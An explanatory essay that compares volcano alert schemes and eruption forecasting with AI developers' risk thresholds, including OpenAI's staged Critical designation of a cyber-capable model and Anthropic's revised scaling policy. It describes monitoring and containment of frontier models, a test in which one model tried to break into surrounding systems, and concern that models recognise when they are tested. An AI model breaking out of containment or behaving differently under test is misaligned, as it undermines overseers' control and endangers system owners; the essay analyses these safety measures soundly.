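- Judges dismissed the charges against the National Emergency Management Agency, two travel companies and the three brothers behind Whakaari Management.
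- A district court convicted Whakaari Management in October 2023. In February 2025 the High Court overturned the conviction, holding that the company had granted access to the island but had not controlled what the tour operators did there.

The courts therefore placed the responsibility on the businesses that ran the trips. No rule linked the alert level to access, so the courts had no reason to decide whether level 2 should have closed the island. A 2021 review of WorkSafe found that the regulator had also fallen short in supervising the tours. Several bodies knew the alert level or had some authority over the visits, but none had a clear duty to ask whether people should still land after the level rose.

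A Japanese-style instruction at level 2 would have kept the visitors away from the crater and saved their lives that day. It would also have closed the island during every earlier spell of unrest, most of which passed without harming anyone. The tour companies, and probably the nearest town, would have asked GNS Science to go back to level 1. Those are serious drawbacks, but the existing arrangement left the judgement to the people with the most to lose by cancelling. A scheme could avoid both problems by keeping the level advisory and requiring a named public official to decide on access, and publish the decision, each time the level changes.

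### Telephone calls, plans and standing groups

Advisory levels work best where scientists and officials already know each other. After a change of level, the American observatories make a round of telephone calls, known as the call-down. The order of the calls depends on who owns the land, who has jurisdiction, how the volcano is behaving and which hazards it poses. A phone call is not technically an official warning, so scientists can use it to raise a concern that the observatory isn't ready to put in writing. Users told Fearnley and Beaven that they preferred uncertain news to none.

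The calls are useful only if the person who answers knows what to do next, so observatories and local agencies in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii and the town of Mammoth Lakes, California, have written coordination plans. Each plan covers the volcano's history and hazards, the landowners and agencies involved, and what each will do in a crisis. The drafting meetings may matter more than the document, because officials learn what each level is likely to mean at that volcano and scientists learn what the officials will have to decide. A scientist at the Long Valley observatory, which is responsible for Mammoth Lakes, hoped that officials would get "some sense of our level of anxiety" and so understand the levels better.

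New Zealand has five standing groups for the same purpose, made up of scientists, emergency managers, Māori tribal groups, health agencies and infrastructure companies. Das and colleagues report that such groups improved communication before, during and after the 2007 mudflow that scientists had long expected from Ruapehu's crater lake. But as Whakaari shows, a network of agencies can't protect people whose safety depends on a private company's decision.

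This contact takes staff time and money, and it can make the alert level look unnecessary. Fearnley and Beaven suggest that the level may not be needed where scientists and officials talk regularly. That is probably true for the officials on the call list, but cruise passengers aren't on it, so they depend on the level or on someone who has read it for them.

### What OpenAI requires at High and Critical

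AI companies have chosen levels that trigger actions, at least on paper. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires security controls during the development of a High model and safeguards before its release. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The deadline is earlier because an unreleased Critical model could still do great damage if someone stole it or if it acted against its developers.

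The framework does not contain a fixed list of safeguards for either level. OpenAI describes how its staff should choose them for each release:

1. Identify the plausible ways in which the model could lead to severe harm in that release.
2. Find safeguards that would block each one.
3. Choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the score it must reach.
4. Write the results and the remaining risk into the Safeguards Report.

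The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stricter conditions. It aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible. Japanese councils similarly fit the exclusion distance to each mountain, but the Safety Advisory Group's members all work for the company seeking the release.

If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards at once, without waiting for the formal decision. This is sensible because safeguards take time to build, just as a mayor needs time to arrange evacuation buses before a volcano reaches Level 5.

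At Critical, the 2025 text tells OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, an instruction as blunt as any in Japan. OpenAI expected to have updated the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it left little margin. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way when Astra was already nearing the cyber threshold. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later. The halt always depended on a standard that OpenAI would write, so OpenAI also controlled when the condition was met.

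By November the safeguards during development had become more concrete. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside isolated computing environments, and has its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors all internal model use that involves tools. Constantin put the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20 percent, which gives some idea of how much computing a developer could save by deciding that a model is not quite Critical.

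### Anthropic's two columns

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. The table condenses Anthropic's wording.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic recommends that every developer demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better: filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, searches for ways around the filters, and security controls | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
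| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same for well-funded teams, which probably requires security near SL4, a demanding grade defined by the research organisation RAND |
| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
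| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue far stronger security, log all critical development work, test alignment systematically and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Even state-backed users and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, gain no significant help, and the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

The middle column lists work Anthropic can do, and the right-hand column describes a result. A company could complete all of that work and still fall short of the result, and Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI advanced enough to reach the research threshold.

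Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attached a list of required controls to each AI Safety Level. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. The change is reasonable because it is hard to specify the best protection against a model nobody has built. The drawback, as with Ontake's Level 4 criteria, is that people must judge what counts as strong. Anthropic concedes that two companies may disagree widely about this and would like independent bodies or governments to judge.

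Some of Anthropic's obligations are procedural. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve most of these reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

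Anthropic also publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings between April and September. The result is encouraging, although Anthropic designed and graded the test itself.

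The policy has fewer provisions for the kind of notification that makes volcano alert levels usable. It requires the executives to promptly inform the board and the trust after approving a Risk Report, but it has nothing like a call-down to the hospitals, power companies or police who would deal with an attack. Its closest equivalent to a coordination plan is a promise to share recommendations on biological threats with policymakers.

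### OpenAI's rival clause

A developer can change the requirements attached to a threshold without moving the threshold. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

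The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less once a similar model is available without them. A terrorist whom OpenAI turns away can use the other model, while a legitimate biologist still faces refusals. The conditions do constrain companies, and the public acknowledgement is especially useful because it stops a company from quietly weakening its safeguards and citing a competitor later.

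How much the clause permits depends on an estimate that is hard to make. In a hypothetical case, a determined group has a 20 percent chance of getting dangerous help from the rival's model and a 1 percent chance of getting it from OpenAI's. OpenAI is considering loosening its safeguards, which would raise the chance for its own model to 10 percent.

- If the two chances are independent, the group's chance of succeeding with at least one model rises from 20.8 percent to 28 percent.
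- If every group that could get past OpenAI's looser safeguards could also get past the rival's, the chance stays at 20 percent.

In both cases OpenAI would remain more protective than the rival, at 10 percent compared with 20. Only the condition on overall risk distinguishes a harmless change from one that adds more than seven percentage points. To apply that condition, the Safety Advisory Group would have to estimate to what extent the same people would succeed against both sets of safeguards, while the company was losing customers.

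Developers could also loosen their safeguards one after another. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards to just above the rival's, a third developer with a similar clause can point to two companies with weaker safeguards. OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid such a race to the bottom, and it does slow one down, but it ties the minimum to the safeguards of the least careful company. The tour operators at Whakaari faced a simpler version of this problem, because keeping one boat in port would not have kept anyone off the island if the passengers could have found another.

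### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, that commitment was no longer unconditional.

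Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since both the overall danger and each company's best choice depend on what other companies do. If one company stopped to build protections while others pressed on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

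In place of the pledge, the policy has commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. The commitment lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match their protections and delay until it can.
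- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments leave Anthropic free to continue in the case that matters most, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The remaining conditions require "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals' private work, and Anthropic judges whether it has that evidence. Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November, so the first half of the first condition may already apply. The second half would be hard to meet while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

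Critics point out that every leading company can make the collective action argument, and if all of them do, nobody stops, even if all would prefer to. They see a pledge to stop regardless as valuable because it does not depend on what the others do, and because a company that abandons it has to do so in public. Outsiders may also have relied on the pledge. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so a weaker promise in one framework may affect what lawmakers consider normal.

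Anthropic's defence is that its presence at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. In his November essay, Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's good practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to copy them. He admits that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts the effect on recruitment but considers Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, getting competitors to match that standard does not justify speeding them up. Amodei and thezvi mostly disagree about how safe Anthropic's current practice is, which better wording in the policy would not resolve.

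The old pledge's value is also questionable, because Anthropic wrote it, interpreted it and could revise it, as it later did. The newer policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but every company has that freedom without a written policy.

Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped general releases of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Amodei called the six-week training delay proactive, not a response to a particular danger.

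Anthropic announced the pause 11 days after its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news, at least at first, and describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. A single market reaction is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a six-month pause, or to one that let a rival take the lead.

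The delay shows that a company may act without a trigger, but outsiders cannot tell from it when the company will do so again. Anthropic may yet add a trigger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a new policy on the speed of AI development, on the reasoning that rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough alone.

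## Deciding when to raise a level

In 2014, officials at Ontake had no agreed rule for how likely an eruption had to be to justify closing the summit. Volcanologists can use such a rule from economics.

### The cost-loss rule

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, consider an official who must either protect people or leave them where they are. Protection costs C whether or not the volcano erupts. If the official does nothing and the volcano erupts, the loss is L. The probability of an eruption in the period is P.

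1. Protecting people costs C.
2. Doing nothing costs L with probability P and nothing otherwise, which is P × L on average.
3. Protecting people is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than P × L, which means when P is greater than C ÷ L.

The cost-loss ratio is C ÷ L, where C is the cost of a protective action and L is the loss it would prevent. If closing a path costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, officials should close it once the chance of an eruption exceeds 1 percent. An evacuation saves lives but not the houses in the path of a lava flow, so L should exclude the houses.

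In the invented example below, tourists visit a volcano's crater and 20,000 people live in a town on its lower slopes. Each action lasts a month, and officials value a life at €1 million. For simplicity, the same eruption threatens both places.

| Action | Cost | Deaths it would prevent in an eruption | Avoidable loss | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the crater | €200,000 | 20 | €20 million | 1% |
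| Evacuate the town | €50 million | 500 | €500 million | 10% |

Suppose scientists put the chance of an eruption that month at 5 percent. Leaving the crater open would cost €1 million on average, five times the cost of closing it. Leaving the town alone would cost €25 million on average, half the cost of evacuating it. Officials should close the crater but not evacuate the town. If a single alert level triggered both actions, they would have to either evacuate 20,000 people too early or close the crater to tourists too late. Each level therefore needs its own trigger, based on the action attached to it.

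For a real evacuation, Marzocchi and Woo use the economic loss per evacuee (R), the amount society will pay to save a life (V), and the share of people at risk who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the eruption came (E). The number of evacuees cancels out:

C ÷ L = R ÷ (V × E)

For Vesuvius, they put R at €8,000 for three months away from home. They inferred V from an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away for good. That is about €8,600 a person to escape a roughly 1 percent chance of dying in an eruption over 40 years, which values a life at about €860,000, and they used €800,000. Simulations of pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot ash and gas, suggested an E of about 10 percent. The formula then gives a trigger of 8,000 ÷ (800,000 × 0.1), or 10 percent.

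The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. If the value were ten times the Italian figure, the trigger at Vesuvius would fall to 1 percent.

This also affects the size of the evacuation zone. A very large eruption of Vesuvius would threaten an outer ring of towns, but even if scientists were certain that a major eruption was coming, the chance of one that large would be only about 10 percent. Marzocchi and Woo conclude that the probability needed to justify evacuating the outer ring is probably higher than that, so officials could never justify evacuating it in advance. Placing a much higher value on life could reverse that conclusion.

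Triggers also differ between people under the formula. Tourists lose little by going home, so officials should send them away sooner than residents. Frail people are more likely to die in an eruption, which raises E and lowers their trigger. Japan's Level 4, at which older residents leave before their neighbours, fits this reasoning. Placing emergency services on alert costs so little that even a low probability justifies it.

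Once the probability passes the trigger, officials may still want to wait for the next bulletin in case the volcano calms down. Marzocchi and Woo weigh the chance of avoiding an unnecessary evacuation against the number of people who would not get out in time. When the trigger is 10 percent and the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, officials should order the evacuation at once if waiting would leave more than an extra 10 percent of the population in the zone. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might leave that many people behind.

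### Why the rule produces false alarms

An official who closes the crater whenever the chance of an eruption reaches 1 percent should expect no eruption after about 99 closures out of 100. If the official evacuates the town at 10 percent, there should be no eruption after about nine evacuations out of ten. These closures and evacuations aren't mistakes, since the official knew the odds, but a hotel owner who has lost a month's income nine times may think they are.

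Marzocchi and Woo leave this loss of credibility out of their formula and hope that public education can limit it. Ardid and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. Some studies of tornado warnings suggest that repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond, while others do not. People have continued to evacuate for tsunami warnings even though many prove false. If a cautious observatory's false alarms do make residents refuse to leave, E falls and the next evacuation needs a higher probability to be worthwhile.

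Scientists have personal reasons to wait for stronger evidence than the rule requires. Marzocchi and Woo describe large eruption exercises near Naples and Auckland in which some volcanologists wanted to call an evacuation only once the probability was fairly high. A scientist can expect blame for a false alarm but can explain a missed eruption by saying that the evidence was incomplete. A 5 percent chance of a pyroclastic flow looks like weak evidence to a scientist but may be intolerable to someone living in its path.

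### How often observatories raise the level in time

Winson and colleagues compared alert levels with the dates on which eruptions began to test whether observatories wait too long to raise the level. Of 291 eruptions, they kept the 194 for which the alert scheme already existed and the record of levels had no gaps. These occurred at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. For each, they followed the level from 30 days before the eruption until the eruption ended. A 60-day window gave the same results.

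| Category | What happened to the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The observatory did not raise it before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | The observatory first raised it after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | The observatory raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | The observatory raised it beforehand, but not high enough to signal a likely eruption | 28 | 14% |
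| Timely | The observatory raised it in steps, and it was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 | 5% |

(The study's text gives 76 missed eruptions, but the total is 194 only if there were 75.) In the sixth category, unrest without eruption, the observatory raised the level and later lowered it, and no eruption came within the next 30 days. These episodes made up 33 percent of all alerts.

The study's 19 percent success rate adds "almost" to "timely". Its more encouraging figure of 55 percent also counts every episode of unrest without eruption as a success, and it leaves the missed eruptions out of the total. The arithmetic is easy to redo:

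- Observatories issued 119 alerts that went with an eruption, including the late ones. Adding unrest without eruption, about 59 cases going by its share, makes 178 alerts.
- The successes are 28 + 10 + 59 = 97, and 97 out of 178 is 55 percent.
- With the 75 missed eruptions in the total, the rate is 97 out of 253, or about 38 percent.
- If unrest without eruption counts as a failure, the rate is 38 out of 253, or about 15 percent.

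The 38 percent figure is the fairest if the level is meant to describe the volcano, because Winson's team read the reports on these episodes and judged that the alerts matched what the volcano was doing. The 15 percent figure measures how often an alert and an eruption occurred together. It is close to the average threat score of 0.20 that Takagi and Yamasato calculated for Japan, although they defined a correct warning differently. None of these figures includes unrest for which nobody raised the level, because it isn't in the records.

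Observatories did better with larger eruptions. The Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) ranks eruptions by size from 0 to 8. Of the 154 eruptions with a VEI of 2 or less, observatories missed 42 percent and had a timely alert for 3 percent. Of the 34 with a VEI of 3, they missed 26 percent and had a timely alert for 12 percent. Only six eruptions were larger, too few to show a trend. Towns benefit from this pattern because large eruptions are their main threat, but even a small eruption can kill people standing at a crater.

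Results also varied by type of volcano. At an open-vent volcano, gas escapes continuously and small eruptions are frequent. At a closed-vent volcano, rising magma has to break rock or clear a blocked conduit, which produces stronger signals. Observatories missed 43 percent of eruptions at open vents and 22 percent at closed ones. But 42 percent of alerts at closed vents were for unrest without an eruption, compared with 28 percent at open vents, probably because magma at closed vents often rises several times before it reaches the surface.

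Volcanoes with better instruments tended to have better alerts, up to a point. At volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers, 14 percent of alerts were timely or almost timely. The share was 43 percent at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and regular ground-movement and gas measurements, and about half at the best-equipped volcanoes, but there were only four of those. Winson's team used each volcano's latest equipment because they couldn't find out what it had when it erupted, so some of the alerts may have come from a poorer network than the one they recorded.

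### Why alerts come late

Some phreatic eruptions, such as Mayon's in the Philippines in May 2013, give scientists almost no warning. Lowering the threshold for raising the alert level would not help in such cases, because the estimated probability of an eruption never rises. Officials would have to restrict access permanently or accept the risk.

In other cases there are signals, but the process for changing the level is too slow. Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions*, point out that outside a crisis a level can stay in place for a long time, because scientists have to meet and agree before they change it. A build-up lasting a few hours can begin and end between two meetings.

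Observatories may also deliberately keep a level low. Winson and colleagues suspect that staff fear alarming the public or driving away tourists. At Sinabung, in Indonesia, the observatory kept the level below the maximum in 2013 while ash columns reached 7 to 10 km, because few people were in danger. It waited until the lava dome was likely to collapse. This would count against the observatory under the study's scoring, but the decision was reasonable if the top level meant evacuation. The scoring also penalizes New Zealand, whose levels rise above 2 only when a volcano is erupting.

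The record improved after about 2003, as observatories issued more alerts per eruption. Winson's team recommend raising levels more freely, noting that missed and late alerts far outnumber premature ones. But they count an alert as premature only if an eruption follows, which excludes the usual false alarm, unrest without eruption. There were about 59 of those, compared with five premature alerts and 151 missed or late ones. The balance still favours raising levels sooner, but by less than the comparison with premature alerts alone implies.

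### Forecasting tools

If scientists' meetings are too slow, a computer could watch the instruments between them. Dempsey, Cronin and their University of Auckland colleagues built such a system for Whakaari, using data from one seismometer about 1 km from the vents:

1. They divided nine years of tremor records into overlapping 48-hour windows and calculated 706 statistics for each, such as its average strength and how strongly it rose and fell every four hours.
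2. They labelled each window according to whether an eruption followed within the next 48 hours.
3. They kept the statistics that differed most clearly between the two groups and used them to train 100 decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a prediction.
4. The system issues an alert when 80 of the 100 trees predict an eruption, and cancels it after 48 hours below that number.

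The team tested the system on each eruptive period after training it on the others. It gave alerts before five of seven eruptions, including one 17 hours before the December 2019 eruption. Scoop published the university's announcement as *Eruption Alert System Would Have Given 16 Hours’ Warning At Whakaari*. That warning is a reconstruction, because the developers already knew when the volcano had erupted when they designed the system and chose its settings.

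Over the nine years there would have been 58 alerts, covering 8.5 percent of the time, and five of them contained an eruption. The trigger is the 80-tree threshold, though the announcement describes it as an 8.5 percent probability of an eruption, or about 1 in 12. That 1 in 12 is the share of alerts that contained an eruption. The developers expected the island to be closed for about a month a year.

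A stricter setting of 93 trees would have cut the alerts to 26, of which about 15 percent contained an eruption, but it would have missed one more eruption. The cost-loss rule favours the looser setting, even though the stricter one looks more accurate. The 32 extra alerts would have caught one extra eruption, a chance of about 3 percent each, and in the invented example above, closing a crater is worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of eruption.

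Before the fatal eruption, officials already had a forecast that passed this test. Scientists had estimated an 8 to 14 percent chance of an eruption in the four weeks from 2 December 2019, but the operators did not have to act when the estimate reached a set level. A faster forecast would have had the same weakness unless someone had to act on it.

Dempsey's team also showed how easily such a system can look better than it is. After seeing the whole record, they chose two statistics by hand and set an alert for whenever both were high. This produced only 12 alerts and caught six of the seven eruptions, but they expected it to perform very poorly in future because they had fitted it to eruptions they already knew about. The main system then ran live for 18 months from February 2020. Whakaari did not erupt in that time, and distant earthquakes set off three false alerts.

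Most volcanoes have too few recorded eruptions to train a forecasting model of their own. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, therefore pooled data from 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes to train a model, and tested it on volcanoes excluded from its training data. It scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, meaning that it would rate a random period before an eruption as more dangerous than a random quiet period about four times out of five. It also scored 0.8 for phreatic (steam-driven) eruptions, compared with 0.74 for a simple measure of ground shaking. The team said it was premature to call the model good enough for operational use.

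Ardid and colleagues (2026) asked whether imperfect eruption forecasts would still be worth having, combining the costs of false alarms and missed eruptions at five volcanoes. At Ontake, closing the summit in response to a forecasting model's alerts in 2013 and 2014 would have avoided about 90 percent of the losses, despite 40 false alarms. At Whakaari, the saving was about 36 percent over ten years.

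These savings are probably higher than officials would achieve in practice. The calculation compares them with officials who never act, and assumes that everyone leaves when told to. The team acknowledge that the best trigger is known only in hindsight, and some of them built the forecasting systems. The Ontake figure also rests on one eruption. But the general finding agrees with the cost-loss rule. A forecast that is usually wrong can still be valuable when a closure is cheap and an eruption may kill dozens of people.

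### Raising a threshold when the tests are unclear

AI developers have also raised levels before they were sure. In a precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule that out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections although it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July, and in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

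The cost-loss rule shows when this makes sense, but it needs an extra step for AI because a dangerous ability, unlike an eruption, causes harm only if somebody uses it or the model acts on it. Suppose extra safeguards cost a developer $20 million a year and the disaster they guard against would cost $200 billion. If a model with the ability and no safeguards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to that disaster in a year, the average avoidable loss would be $200 million a year. The safeguards would be worth their cost if the chance that the model has the ability were above 10 percent.

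In the earlier example of a clean evaluation, a 12.5 percent chance of the ability remained, so the developer should add the safeguards even though the model passed its test. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the trigger would be a 1 percent chance of the ability, and if it were 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would be worthwhile only if the developer were certain of the ability. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a factor of ten, so the rule gives no usable number for AI yet. The rule still shows what a developer has to assume to call a safeguard unnecessary.

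"Cannot rule out" also has no probability attached. Taken literally, it would require safeguards at any probability above zero, so in practice the developer decides how much doubt is enough. The developer bears most of the cost of raising a level, while most of the loss from a disaster would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would wait too long to raise the level, as tour operators might. But safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra could slow or stop defensive cybersecurity work, and C should include that lost protection.

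### Astra, from possible to confirmed

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed public example of a developer raising a level in stages. It took 25 days.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | Controls it announced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of all use of Astra as an agent; a pause on internal work that did not meet the new requirements |
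| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | The strictest security for all Astra and cyber work, controls so that one break-in cannot open a path to the internet, and a procedure for stopping suspicious activity; many tasks still on hold |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Advanced cyber use limited at first to a small group of testers, stricter refusals for high-risk accounts, and monitors that can stop unauthorised actions in customers' sessions |

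OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It announced the finding while testing continued, and said it would bring in government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

OpenAI had no official level for a model that might be Critical, so "cannot rule out" served as one. The phrase worked much like a Watch, since outsiders learned that danger had increased and staff began taking precautions before the final decision.

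The procedure OpenAI described on 18 August specifies what to do when an alert is uncertain. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find that the model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At Ontake, by contrast, the summit stayed open when the signal was unclear. OpenAI's rule is practical because pausing one computing task for a while causes little disruption, so it would not transfer directly to evacuating a town.

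By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

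In expert-led assessments, Astra attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. Its browser attack began when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected systems. The Critical threshold refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so the designation involves some extrapolation. OpenAI also did not name the experts. An outsider has less to check than a volcanologist who can download the seismic record. But the extrapolation is in the cautious direction, and the cost-loss rule does not require proof.

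The formal Critical designation changed less than its name suggests. OpenAI had already tightened its controls on development, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. When it announced that Astra was Critical, it also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, so the public learned of the higher level and OpenAI's response at the same time. The August announcements had given some warning, but a reader who saw only the September one would have had no time to prepare.

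OpenAI's evidence on Astra's behaviour is weaker than its evidence on Astra's ability. In a simulation based on the July attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The difference is large, but a more capable model may also be better at recognising that it is being tested.

### What a record like Winson's would need for AI

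Winson and colleagues could grade alert levels because a Smithsonian Institution catalogue gave the start date of each eruption. A similar study of AI thresholds would need an agreed event in place of the eruption.

Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, is the obvious event to count, but everyone hopes it never happens. Even for volcanoes, Winson's team had only six large eruptions, too few to draw conclusions.

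Counting smaller incidents as eruptions would give more data and more disputes. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not rated Critical (Astra was the first to get that rating). If the attack counts as an eruption, the level was too low when it began. But the damage fell far short of severe harm, and if that rules the attack out, it is not evidence that the rating was wrong. Someone would have to define an eruption before looking at the cases, or each company could choose the definition that suited it.

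The event could instead be the model gaining the ability. Researchers could keep old models and retest them as elicitation improves. If a cleared model turned out to have had the ability at release, that would count as a missed alert. This would also catch mistakes that had not yet caused harm, which an incident count can't do. Developers would have to keep giving outsiders access to withdrawn models, and thresholds would have to stay the same long enough to compare. Winson's team discarded volcanoes with broken records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their schemes so often that much of their history would be discarded by the same standard.

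Unlike volcano alert levels, AI safeguards are supposed to prevent the event being warned about. If OpenAI limits access to a model it rates Critical and no attack follows, researchers can't tell from the record whether the safeguards worked or nobody was going to attack. To find out, they would need to know how many serious attempts the safeguards blocked, or have evidence of what people did with a similar model that lacked them.

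The record would also have to include every model that a developer tested and cleared. A list of only precautionary classifications would have the same flaw as the 55 percent figure, because it would leave out the cases where nobody raised the level.

Even Astra's alert, with three dated announcements, would be hard to classify as timely or late. OpenAI published the dates when it began to suspect that the model had the ability and when it became convinced, but an alert's timing can only be judged against the date when the model gained the ability. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so OpenAI could run its September tests on the earlier copies. If a copy from June could already break into the browser, the alert of 7 August was late.

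## Deciding when to lower a level

Every alert has to end, whether or not the volcano erupted. When officials lower the level, they reopen roads and people go back towards the crater, so lowering it too soon endangers people the scheme had protected.

### Why lowering is harder than raising

Staff at Ontake can raise the level on any one sign. Before they lower it, they need to know that no signs remain, which takes working instruments, clear weather and time. Even when all the readings are quiet, the unrest may only have paused. Ontake has tended to erupt when its earthquakes seemed to be dying down, and Asama erupted twice in August 2019 without its usual signs.

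Scientists also risk more blame for lowering a level than for leaving it alone. If a volcano erupts while the level is unchanged, they can say that the evidence was incomplete, but if it erupts a week after they lowered the level, they have just told the public that activity had eased. New Zealand's bulletins name the duty volcanologist, so readers would know who signed the last one.

Keeping the level up as a precaution costs hotels another month's income and may prevent farmers from reaching their animals. People also get used to a level that never changes, as officials feared pilots would at Kilauea. An observatory that finds it hard to lower a level may hesitate to raise it next time.

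### Waiting periods, wording and written criteria

The simplest way to decide when to lower a level is to set a minimum waiting period. On 30 October 2025, scientists raised the alert level at Whakaari after a possible eruption that lasted a few minutes. They said the new level would stay in place for at least 48 hours before they reassessed it, according to 1News' *White Island alert raised after 'possible eruption' unfolds* (2025). A fixed minimum gives local businesses less reason to lobby for an early reversal.

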